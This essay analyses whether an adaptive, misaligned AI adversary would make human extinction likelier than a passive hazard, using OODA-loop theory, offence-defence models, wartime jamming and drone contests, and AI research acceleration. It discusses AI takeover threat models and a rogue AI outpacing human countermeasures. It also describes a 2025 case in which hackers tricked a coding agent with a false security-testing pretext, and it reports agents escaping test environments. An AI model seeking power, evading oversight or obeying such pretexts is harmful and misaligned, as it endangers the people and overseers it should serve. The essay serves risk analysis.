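# Adaptive countermeasures against an AI adversary and the risk of human extinction

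## Hazards, adversaries and the argument in outline

Risk analysts distinguish between hazards and adversaries. A hazard, such as a flood, is a source of harm that does not respond to what its victims do. If a town raises its levee by a metre, the river does not rise in response, and engineers can work out from past floods how much safer the town has become. An adversary, such as a burglar, is an agent that pursues a goal against opposition and can adapt its actions to that opposition. If a householder fits a better lock to the front door, the burglar may try a window or wait until the family goes on holiday, so the strength of the lock is a poor guide to the safety of the house.

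Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) think that a hostile AI would resemble the burglar, and that this makes it more likely to cause human extinction than an asteroid or a natural plague that did the same initial damage. An asteroid strikes once, whereas a hostile AI might watch how people defended themselves, change its methods and keep going until nobody was left. People would adapt too, and much of the disagreement is over which side would adapt better.

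The distinction comes from older work, much of it on terrorism. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) observe that probabilistic risk analysis has worked well for natural and engineering hazards, whereas terrorists and hostile states can look for vulnerabilities and adapt their plans. Zhuang and Bier (2007), who modelled how to divide a defence budget between terrorism and natural disasters, call the two problems fundamentally different for the same reason. A ranking of likely targets can even become wrong once defenders act on it, since an attacker who sees the top targets fortified will choose one lower down. The US Department of Homeland Security included the distinction in its 2010 glossary of risk terms. The entry reprinted in IADC Lexicon's *Adaptive Risk* covers people who "can change their behavior or characteristics in reaction to" protective measures. IADC Lexicon's *Non-adaptive Risk*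 uses the path of a tornado as its example.

Safety engineers often use "hazard" more loosely, for any potential source of harm. Chin (2025) follows that convention in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and counts some abilities of AI models as hazards. The argument about extinction requires the narrower sense, because every part of it depends on whether the threat responds.

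A countermeasure is an action that defeats a particular attack or a particular defence, so either side can use one. A householder can fit a lock to keep a burglar out, and the burglar can bring a crowbar to force the lock. An adaptation cycle is the time one side takes to notice a change, work out an answer and put it into effect. A burglar who meets a new lock on Monday, learns how to force it by Thursday and comes back on Saturday has a cycle of five days. If the householder needs a month to notice the damage and change the lock again, the burglar can get in several times first. But a short cycle does not help the burglar if the new lock also stops the next ten methods the burglar thinks of. Cost matters as well as time, and the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of preventing the attack is usually called the offence-defence balance.

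### From passive tools to AI agents

Most technologies, like floods, can do harm but don't work against the people trying to stop them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with an AI system that sought power, which would be working to undermine the people who wanted to stop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the same contrast, stating without qualification that other technologies do not actively resist attempts to limit their effects.

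Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more guarded. They grant that a microscope or a motor has a fairly fixed function, but point out that ordinary software has long reacted to its surroundings and that even a thermostat responds to temperature without learning anything. They also distinguish two processes that are both called adaptation. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once trained, a language model can also respond differently to new instructions and observations without any change to its parameters. Neither process gives the system permission or means to act on the world.

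The second process is enough for the extinction argument, provided that the system has some means to act. A system whose route is blocked can adapt without retraining. It only needs to detect the failure and try something else, as AI agents already do.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions with little human direction. Usually a language model proposes a step, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. As of December 2026, agents can write, run and correct programs, look things up, operate online services and keep notes from one session to the next. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. They still make mistakes, especially on long and complicated tasks. They run on chips that people build, power and repair. Their permissions are supposed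 to limit what they can reach, but in 2026 some agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

### Extinction, collapse, takeover and disempowerment

Extinction means the death of every human. A catastrophe that killed eight billion people and left ten thousand alive would not be extinction, though some forecasts count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and technology that sustain the modern world. It may or may not be reversible, and many people could survive it.

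A takeover happens when AI systems gain control over human affairs and humans cannot reverse it, whether or not anyone dies. Permanent disempowerment is the lasting loss of any meaningful human influence over the future. The two overlap heavily, since AI systems that gain such control take influence away from people. But people could also lose their influence by handing over one decision after another, even if no AI system tried to take it, and they might stay healthy and prosperous throughout.

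Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. If an AI system shut down the world's electricity grids for a year, that would go a long way towards showing that AI could cause a collapse, but it would not explain how subsistence farmers and remote islanders would die. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked global institutions would still need "an additional mechanism to eliminate all surviving humans". A takeover would not automatically lead to extinction either, because a system with secure control might have no reason to kill anybody.

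Published estimates often fail to distinguish these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, means extinction to some people and collapse or loss of control to others. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They disagree, but it is hard to tell by how much without knowing what each was estimating. Carlsmith's argument has six premises and concludes with permanent disempowerment, so the probability he attached to it (about 5 per cent by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022) is not a probability of extinction. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers described in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins' *Extinction of the human species* (2025), between 38 and 51 per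 cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a one-in-ten chance to extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome", so that result is not an estimate for extinction alone either.

### The argument in six premises

The argument from adaptation to extinction runs as follows.

1. Some AI system pursues an end that human survival obstructs.
2. Against a threat that does not respond to them, some humans would survive.
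3. An AI system could observe human defences and change its methods.
4. It could do so faster than humans could answer.
5. It could keep going through setbacks and after society had collapsed.
6. Humans could not keep up, even with AI systems of their own.

Therefore extinction is likelier from such a system than from an equally destructive hazard.

The conclusion is a comparison. If D stands for some fixed amount of initial destruction, it amounts to

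P(extinction | D, adversary) > P(extinction | D, hazard).

This inequality could hold even if both probabilities were tiny, and it implies nothing about how likely a hostile AI is. It also doesn't strictly need all six premises. An AI system's ability to search for survivors would by itself raise the left-hand side, and premises 4 and 6 mostly determine by how much. But people can deter, deceive or bargain with an adversary, unlike an asteroid, and this lowers the left-hand side somewhat.

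Premise 1 is an assumption made for the sake of argument. The system would be a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues ends its makers or users did not intend. By the time it threatened everyone, it would presumably also be a rogue AI, acting outside the control of any person or organisation. It need not be conscious or hate anybody. In Carlsmith's account, the danger arises because power is useful for achieving almost any objective, and people who want to keep control are an obstacle to gaining it.

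Premise 2 has fairly good support. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that no credible work explains how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and they think nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly. They also cite an estimate, from the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, along with the caution that modern civilization is fragile in ways that early humans' lives were not. Geography also helps people survive. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best withstand global catastrophes, identifies isolation and self-sufficiency in food as among the most common sources of resilience, though no place is resilient to everything. The premise fails for a large enough hazard. An asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago might kill everyone, and if it did, an adversary could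 hardly do worse. The comparison therefore matters only for threats that would leave survivors. A team from the research institute RAND, writing in Scientific American, thought that even a hostile AI would probably leave some.

Premise 3 covers more than trying another way in. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* (Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues, 2018) lists the options open to an attacker who meets a new defence: switch tactics or targets, hide from the defence, get round it, attack it directly, or accept the losses. It illustrates them with the record of al-Qa'ida and associated groups. An AI system would need to be good at several of these, which is a different skill from solving technical problems. Sienicki and Sienicki call this skill strategic competence, and say that anyone who describes an AI outmanoeuvring its opponents must explain why the AI would have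 it.

They apply the same standard to every other step. In what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach, they break a story about catastrophe into its transitions and ask what could cause or stop each one. A typical pathway starts with dangerous AI activity that has serious effects in the world. The effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and a civilization-scale catastrophe follows. Then survival or recovery fails. "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument," they write, and blocking one essential transition lowers the risk from that pathway, though other routes may remain.

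Their bookkeeping shows where adaptation matters most. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term allows for a gradual loss of control without a catastrophe. The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it, so it is not evidence that the risk is high or low. When the formula is applied only to extinction, Q is the chance that some humans live on after the catastrophe. The argument from adaptation is largely that this chance is lower when the cause of the catastrophe can respond to what the survivors do.

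It also affects how much reassurance many barriers should provide. Suppose five barriers stand between an accident and extinction, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence, because barriers often share infrastructure, institutions or mistaken beliefs. An adversary makes the assumption even less reliable, since it can look for whatever the barriers have in common and concentrate on that. The adversary would still have to find that common element and get past people who were repairing the barriers in the meantime.

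People dispute premises 4 and 6 the most, though the best evidence for this is indirect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk, then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In nearly 7,500 conflicting pairs, they looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. On average, 40 per cent of these were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the researchers did not sort the arguments by the six premises above, but their comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy fits the premises closely.

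LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, which amounts to denying premise 4. He also denies premise 6, arguing that new technology has always led to countermeasures, in what he describes as a game of cat and mouse. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that this process allows for mistakes only when people can recover from them, as a company can after a cyberattack, and that no one could recover from extinction.

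History gives LeCun some support. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all built effective safety institutions, but add that institutions can improve and still fall behind. Those industries also learned mostly from hazards. A badly designed fuel valve keeps failing in the same way until investigators understand it, whereas an adversary might not give them time to learn. Still, institutions that respond more slowly than AI systems change would not necessarily lose, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. Many versions of the argument avoid this difficulty by assuming superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. That makes premises 4 and 6 easier to believe, but it adds a large assumption.

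None of the root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy is about premise 5, which is odd, because without it the argument might establish a takeover or a collapse but not extinction. To keep running after society collapsed, an AI system would need to become self-sufficient, able to maintain its power, chips and machines without human labour, before the people it depended on died. Chin complains of a "notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" in writing about AI catastrophe, and an argument for extinction needs them most at premise 5.

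## How contests of measure and countermeasure run

Premises 4 and 6 of the argument are about which side adapts faster and what happens to the slower one. Military theorists asked these questions long before they came up in debates about AI. Their best-known answer comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force pilot who became a theorist of war.

### Boyd's loop

In Boyd's account, every decision-maker repeats four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed. The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again. One pass through this "OODA loop" is an adaptation cycle. A fighter pilot completes a cycle in seconds, while an army that has to design and build a new weapon may need months.

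The usual thinking, as Price (2023) explains, is that a side able to "turn inside" its opponent's decision cycle takes the initiative by forcing the opponent to keep observing and deciding afresh. A US Marine Corps manual, quoted in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, credits Boyd with the view that the faster side "gains an advantage that increases with each cycle", because the slower side's reactions fall further behind events. In a dogfight, for example, by the time the slower pilot has answered one turn, the opponent is already well into a second.

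INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an over-simplification of Boyd's work. If the claim were always true, premise 4 would almost settle the matter. One problem is bad orientation. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) treats a decision as a hypothesis and an action as a test of it, so a side that misreads its information and then speeds up only reaches the wrong action sooner. In an example from Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, side B acts faster than side A but heads the wrong way, which helps A. On this reading, Boyd would still have called A's loop the quicker one, because A controlled the pace of events. But if "quicker" means "in control", the theory that the quicker side wins explains little.

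The passages on Boyd in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) emphasise relative tempo more than absolute speed, and also stress changes of rhythm that keep the opponent from spotting a pattern. *Initial Thoughts On Boyd* (2019) limits the theory to contests in which acting takes about as long as orienting, or less, and in which actions take few resources, can be reversed quickly and have strong immediate effects. Dogfights fit this description, but weapons production does not, because a general who realises within an hour that the army needs a new radar will still wait months for it.

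### A simple model of exposure

A little arithmetic helps to show what a faster cycle gains. The model here is an illustration and does not describe any real conflict. Suppose that an attacker brings in a new method every A days and that the defender needs D days to counter each one. The share of time in which the defender has no answer to the latest method is

share undefended = D/A, up to a maximum of 1.

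With A = 90 and D = 30, the defender is exposed for a third of the time. If A falls to 30, the defender is always exposed, because a new method arrives on the day the previous one stops working. If A falls to 15, the defender is still always exposed, but the attacker has two working methods at any moment instead of one.

The share of time the defender is exposed depends only on the ratio of D to A. If both sides become ten times faster, so that A = 9 and D = 3, the defender is still exposed for a third of the time. But each gap now lasts three days instead of thirty, which is too short for an attack that needs a week to do serious harm. Speeding up both sides equally can therefore help the defender.

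The model omits a lot, including defences that stop whole classes of attack. If the defender's existing precautions defeat nine out of ten new methods, an attacker with A = 30 gets a working method only every 300 days, and a defender with D = 30 is exposed for a tenth of the time instead of all of it, without having become any faster. A defender can also start work before a method appears, if the method is easy enough to predict.

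Cost and the attacker's own losses are missing too. Either side may run out of money or ideas, and some countermeasures cost more than the damage they prevent. A burglar who tries a new method every week also gives the police a new chance to catch him every week. A month without a defence need not mean defeat, since the householder may lose a television and still fit the new lock.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

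In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the offence-defence balance for wars over territory as the ratio of the cost of the forces the attacker needs to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending ones, the ratio is three to one and the defender has the advantage. They were replying to critics who said that the concept had no agreed definition and could not be measured.

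Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this ratio can change direction as both sides invest more, though people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. In their example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker can concentrate on the open half, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value.

One of their models concerns "zero days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Say that a program contains N flaws, that the attacker finds x of them and that the defender finds and repairs y. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to have left to exploit is

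x × (N − y)/N.

Suppose there are 100 flaws to find. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to keep 9, since the defender will probably have found different ones. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to keep 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker can expect to keep only 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker keeps none. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after it. Garfinkel and Dafoe get a similar curve for ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front but large ones can fill it.

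The turn towards defence depends on the defender being able to cover everything, which isn't always possible. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, nine per cent of the missiles get through on average. Ten missiles therefore mean an average of 0.9 hits on the ship and a hundred missiles mean nine, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably favours the attacker more and more as numbers grow, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a solid wall.

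They apply their argument to AI by considering automated tools for finding software flaws. These tools would tend to help attackers at first, but would decisively help defenders if the tools ever found most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They hedge the claim about attackers, because two automated tools may find the same flaws more often than two people would, which would help the defender from the start.

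These models cover a single round, with all the investment made at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that further rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth. This is a large gap here, because an adaptive adversary by definition plays several rounds. The fixed N is another large gap, because an attacker who invents a new kind of attack adds to the list of things the defender has to cover, and may add them faster than the defender can cover them.

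Garfinkel and Dafoe also insist that the offense-defense balance is always relative to a particular objective. How easy it is to steal data is weak evidence of how easy it is to take territory, and weaker evidence of how easy it is to kill everyone.

### Radio beams and radar, 1940–43

In 1940 German bombers found British cities at night by flying along one radio beam until it crossed another. British scientists worked out in June how this system, Knickebein, operated, and by September they were jamming it. Germany already had a more precise system, X-Gerät, which led the bombers to Coventry on 14 November. The British tried to jam it that night, but their transmitters sent the wrong tone, which the German receivers filtered out. The British learned the right tone from equipment in a crashed bomber and corrected their jammers within weeks.

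By the time Germany began regular use of a third system, Y-Gerät, early in 1941, British scientists had anticipated it and could interfere with it almost at once. D had fallen from three months to nearly nothing, mostly because the defenders had learned how their opponents thought. Even so, the heavy raids continued until most of the German bombers went east for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

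The roles then reversed. By 1942 Britain knew that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes, but it waited more than a year to use them because it feared that Germany would copy the idea. Germany had tested the same thing and held back for the same reason. An attacker's A is partly a choice, and a side that can invent quickly may still prefer to wait. When British bombers dropped foil over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, only 12 out of 791 failed to return. Within weeks German fighters were relying much more on searchlights and the light of fires to find bombers. Over the following autumn and winter, the night fighters received new radar sets that the existing foil did not affect, and British losses rose again.

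### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has gone through many more rounds of measure and countermeasure. A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone cannot pick out its operator's commands or the satellite signals it steers by. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit whose new jammer caught the Russians unprepared, but Russian drones then began to fly around its position. The analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage is temporary.

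Russian forces abandoned electronic warfare equipment early in 2022 but had systematic countermeasures in place by the middle of that year, according to Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025). Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, based on 38 interviews with soldiers, manufacturers, officials and other specialists, reports that small drones used two main frequency bands in 2023. By 2025 they had spread over a much wider range, and there were not enough jammers at the front to cover it.

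Some drones then stopped using radio. On 7 March 2024 a Ukrainian specialist documented Russian drones that trailed a thin optical fibre back to their operators and so had no radio link to jam. Ukraine copied them within a week, but one manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built such a drone in 2022 and had been held up by the price of fibre, then $1,000 for 500 metres. Large-scale production came only in 2024 and 2025. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of those the Ukrainian National Guard used, up from about a fifth. However, the spool is heavy, the fibre catches on trees, and soldiers have taken to shooting the drones down with shotguns.

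Estimates of the adaptation cycle vary widely. CEPA, a think tank, cites the drone expert Samuel Bendett's figure of two weeks to three months for new drones and new defences against them. Molloy gives four to six weeks for a major change to a long-range drone. Defense.info found that Russian changes followed Ukrainian innovations by three to six months. The type of change helps explain the differences, since a new frequency may need only new settings or a small part, while a new interceptor needs a production line.

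For *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, Laichter (2026) visited specialists who take apart the long-range drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. They estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months and that Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three. D/A is therefore between 1.3 and 3. Under the simple A and D model, Ukraine would always face one to three unanswered modifications.

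Ukraine is exposed to Russian air attack but far from defenceless. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the rate fell during 2025, then rose from 80.2 per cent in December to 90 per cent in March 2026. Russia responded with large numbers of jet-powered drones. According to *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), these fly at about 400 km/h, which leaves less time to detect and hit them. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped only 50 to 60 per cent of the jet drones in the summer, then 66 per cent in October and 77.4 per cent in the week of 22–28 November. Most of these figures are Ukraine's own, but they include bad months as well as good ones.

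The model is wrong here because, in it, each modification defeats the defence completely. A drone that is immune to jamming can still be hit by a missile, a gun or another drone. Some modifications also make little difference. The specialists Laichter met had just found a sensor that might let a drone navigate by the Earth's magnetic field when jammers block its satellite signals, but they did not know whether Russia could fit it to more than a handful of drones.

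Cost has mattered as much as speed. Molloy points out that firing a Patriot missile at a $35,000 drone is a poor trade, and that Ukraine's own interceptor drones cost between $1,000 and $5,000. Even so, Ukraine failed to stop 255 jet drones and roughly 70 slower ones in that November week, according to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. Russia, meanwhile, has moved on to cheap cruise missiles.

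### Why such contests rarely end in extermination

Neither of these contests came close to killing everyone on one side, and very few wars do, partly because attackers seldom want that. Victors have usually wanted land, labour, taxes or obedience, and the losers could surrender. This gives little reassurance about the adversary of premise 1, which by assumption has a goal that human survival obstructs.

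A second reason, that defenders spend more when they have more to lose, would carry over to an AI adversary. Accurate long-range rifles made it far easier to shoot a president, but presidents were given armoured cars and bulletproof glass, and assassinations did not become common. Anyone who projects the attacker's progress but assumes the defence stays the same will overestimate the damage. With human survival at stake, people would presumably spend everything they had. The argument assumes that enough money could produce a remedy, and that there would be time to do so.

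Ecology suggests a third reason, which is that predators depend on their prey. In the standard mathematical model of foxes and rabbits, the number of foxes, F, changes at the rate

dF/dt = (cR − m)F,

where R is the number of rabbits, c measures how well rabbits sustain the birth of new foxes and m is the foxes' death rate. Once there are fewer than m/c rabbits, foxes die faster than they breed, and the rabbits eventually recover. Now suppose that the foxes can also eat mice, and that mice add births at a rate s. The equation becomes

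dF/dt = (s + cR − m)F.

If s is greater than m, the foxes keep multiplying however few rabbits are left, so the rabbits never get a chance to recover. A self-sufficient AI system would be like these foxes, while one that still needed human labour would be like foxes that depend on rabbits. Real rabbits can also hide in burrows. In a sealed jar with nowhere to hide, one small species often wipes out another.

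Some people who worry about AI accept all this but reply that the two sides can keep countering each other indefinitely only while the offence-defence balance shifts slowly compared with how fast each side adapts. They expect AI to cause large, sudden shifts, after which the weaker side may never get the chance to respond.

The jet drones are a fair test of this on a small scale. They arrived in large numbers faster than Ukraine could respond, and for some months nearly half got through. Ukraine's defenses weakened but did not collapse, and they had recovered much of their effectiveness by the end of November. To be decisive, then, a shift must come faster than the defender can adapt and also do irreparable damage before the defender catches up.

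K is the time an attack needs to destroy the defender's ability to respond. A defender whose D is shorter than K can recover from several bad months, even if D/A is well above 1. Ukraine's D is four to six months, and nearly five years of war have not destroyed its ability to design and build new defences. The dodo would have needed a great many generations to evolve a fear of sailors and their animals, and it was extinct within about a century of their arrival. The worry about rapid change is therefore sound as far as it goes, but the defender's survival also depends on whether K is longer than D. A hostile AI that brought in a new method every day would be alarming, but to cause human extinction it would still need a method that crippled human resistance faster than people could find an answer.

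The historical record may also mislead here. Historians describe a long contest of measure and countermeasure only when both sides survived long enough to keep adapting, so the sample leaves out most quick defeats. It also cannot include a contest that ended in human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

Extermination is an unusually hard goal for an attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, one gap in the defence is enough for the attacker to gain something, but an attacker trying to kill everyone has to succeed everywhere. If twenty separate refuges each had a 90 per cent chance of falling to an attack, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all twenty would fall on the first attempt would be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If the attacker could return once, with the same odds, to any refuge that held out, each refuge's chance of falling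 would rise to 99 per cent, and the chance of all twenty falling would rise to about 82 per cent. Survivors who used the interval to move or dig in would lower that figure, and an attacker that had learned from the first attempt would raise it.

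## Speed of thought and speed of physical action

Premise 4 is that an AI system could change its methods faster than humans could respond. Part of this is easy to accept. Most people read 200 to 300 words a minute and type far fewer, while a large language model commonly writes a few thousand words a minute and reads a long report in seconds. It doesn't sleep, and with enough chips thousands of copies can run at once. People need time to teach each other a new skill, but an AI agent can write down what worked and every other agent can read the note immediately. However, a system that writes quickly can also produce bad ideas quickly, and thinking faster doesn't speed up some kinds of work.

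### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

A hacking campaign in 2025 gives some idea of how much this speed helps in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected it that September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

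People chose the targets and tricked Claude into helping by claiming to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, often against several targets at once, and kept track of each operation over several days. The hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic had at first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.)

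Even so, the attack took time. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its claims. This is the problem of bad orientation that Boyd's readers warn about.

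The sustained activity also helped expose the hackers. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, using Claude to analyse the data and banning accounts as it found them. This was too slow to protect the organisations the hackers had already broken into, but the bans ended the group's use of those accounts. An AI system running on its own chips would have no account to ban. The models of December 2026 are also considerably more capable than the one the hackers used, so the invented passwords are weak evidence about what an attacker would struggle with now.

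### An adversary that improves during the contest

A human adversary's intelligence changes little over a few days, but an AI adversary might become more capable during the contest. The best recent evidence on how fast AI can improve comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

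Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

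Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one well-known forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

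A rogue AI would not necessarily improve at this rate. Anthropic has researchers, money and enormous data centres. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though staff described "signs of life". A rogue system would need to train its successors on chips that nobody could switch off. In a contest of a few weeks, it probably wouldn't gain much this way. Over several years it might gain a lot, but so might the AI systems on the human side, and the side with more chips would have the advantage.

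### How much a faster thinker gains

Let p be the share of an adaptation cycle that one side spends thinking, and let 1 − p be the share it spends on everything else, such as building things, moving them and waiting for results. Suppose that thinking becomes s times faster and everything else takes as long as before. A cycle that used to take one month now takes (1 − p) + p/s months, so the whole cycle has become faster by a factor of

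1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. If s is 1,000, the cycle becomes about 2 times faster when p is 0.5 and about 91 times faster when p is 0.99.

| Share of the cycle spent thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
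| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When half of a cycle is physical work, a system that thinks a thousand times faster completes the cycle only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times faster. Either system would gain far more by halving the time its physical work takes, which would make it almost twice as fast again.

The formula also shows how giving both sides the same AI could help one more than the other. In the simple model of exposure, with A at 90 days and D at 30, the defender is exposed for a third of the time. Suppose both sides then thought 1,000 times faster. If thinking had taken up 90 per cent of the attacker's cycle but only half of the defender's, A would fall to about 9 days and D to about 15, and the defender would always be exposed. If the shares were swapped, A would fall to about 45 days and D to about 3, and the defender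 would be exposed for only 7 per cent of the time.

AI research takes experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If better algorithms account for all of the acceleration, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding them, so that progress grows with the square root of labour. The researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up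 of about twelve times.

On these figures, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the rate of progress, which corresponds to a p of about 0.56 in the formula. But Cotra's model and the formula give very different answers for larger speed-ups. If researchers worked 1,000 times faster, the square root would make algorithms improve about 32 times as fast, whereas the formula with p = 0.5 never gives more than 2. The same limit came up in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, also of METR, because faster coding can at most double the output if half the work isn't coding and nothing can replace it.

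The square root and the formula rest on different assumptions about whether thinking can replace physical work. A researcher with a thousand hours to plan each experiment might choose better ones and need fewer of them. The square root allows for this, while the formula assumes that the same physical steps remain however well somebody plans them. Some replacement is surely possible, but nobody knows how much, and premise 4 depends heavily on the answer.

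### Contests with a lot of thinking and contests with little

Few people have tried to estimate p for any field. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90 per cent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could plausibly speed up progress tenfold. Mathematicians can check some proofs in milliseconds and need little more than a whiteboard and a laptop.

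Someone attacking a computer can write a program, run it and often see within seconds whether it worked, so p may well be above 0.9. The defender's p is often lower. An AI system might write a patch in minutes, but a hospital still has to test it and find a time to restart its machines.

Persuasion is harder to classify as fast or slow. An AI system can write a message almost instantly, but the recipient needs time to read it, trust the sender and act. Winning over one cautious official might take months, however fast the system thinks. The system could talk to a million people in the meantime and learn from all of them, so it might improve quickly at persuasion in general while making slow progress with that official.

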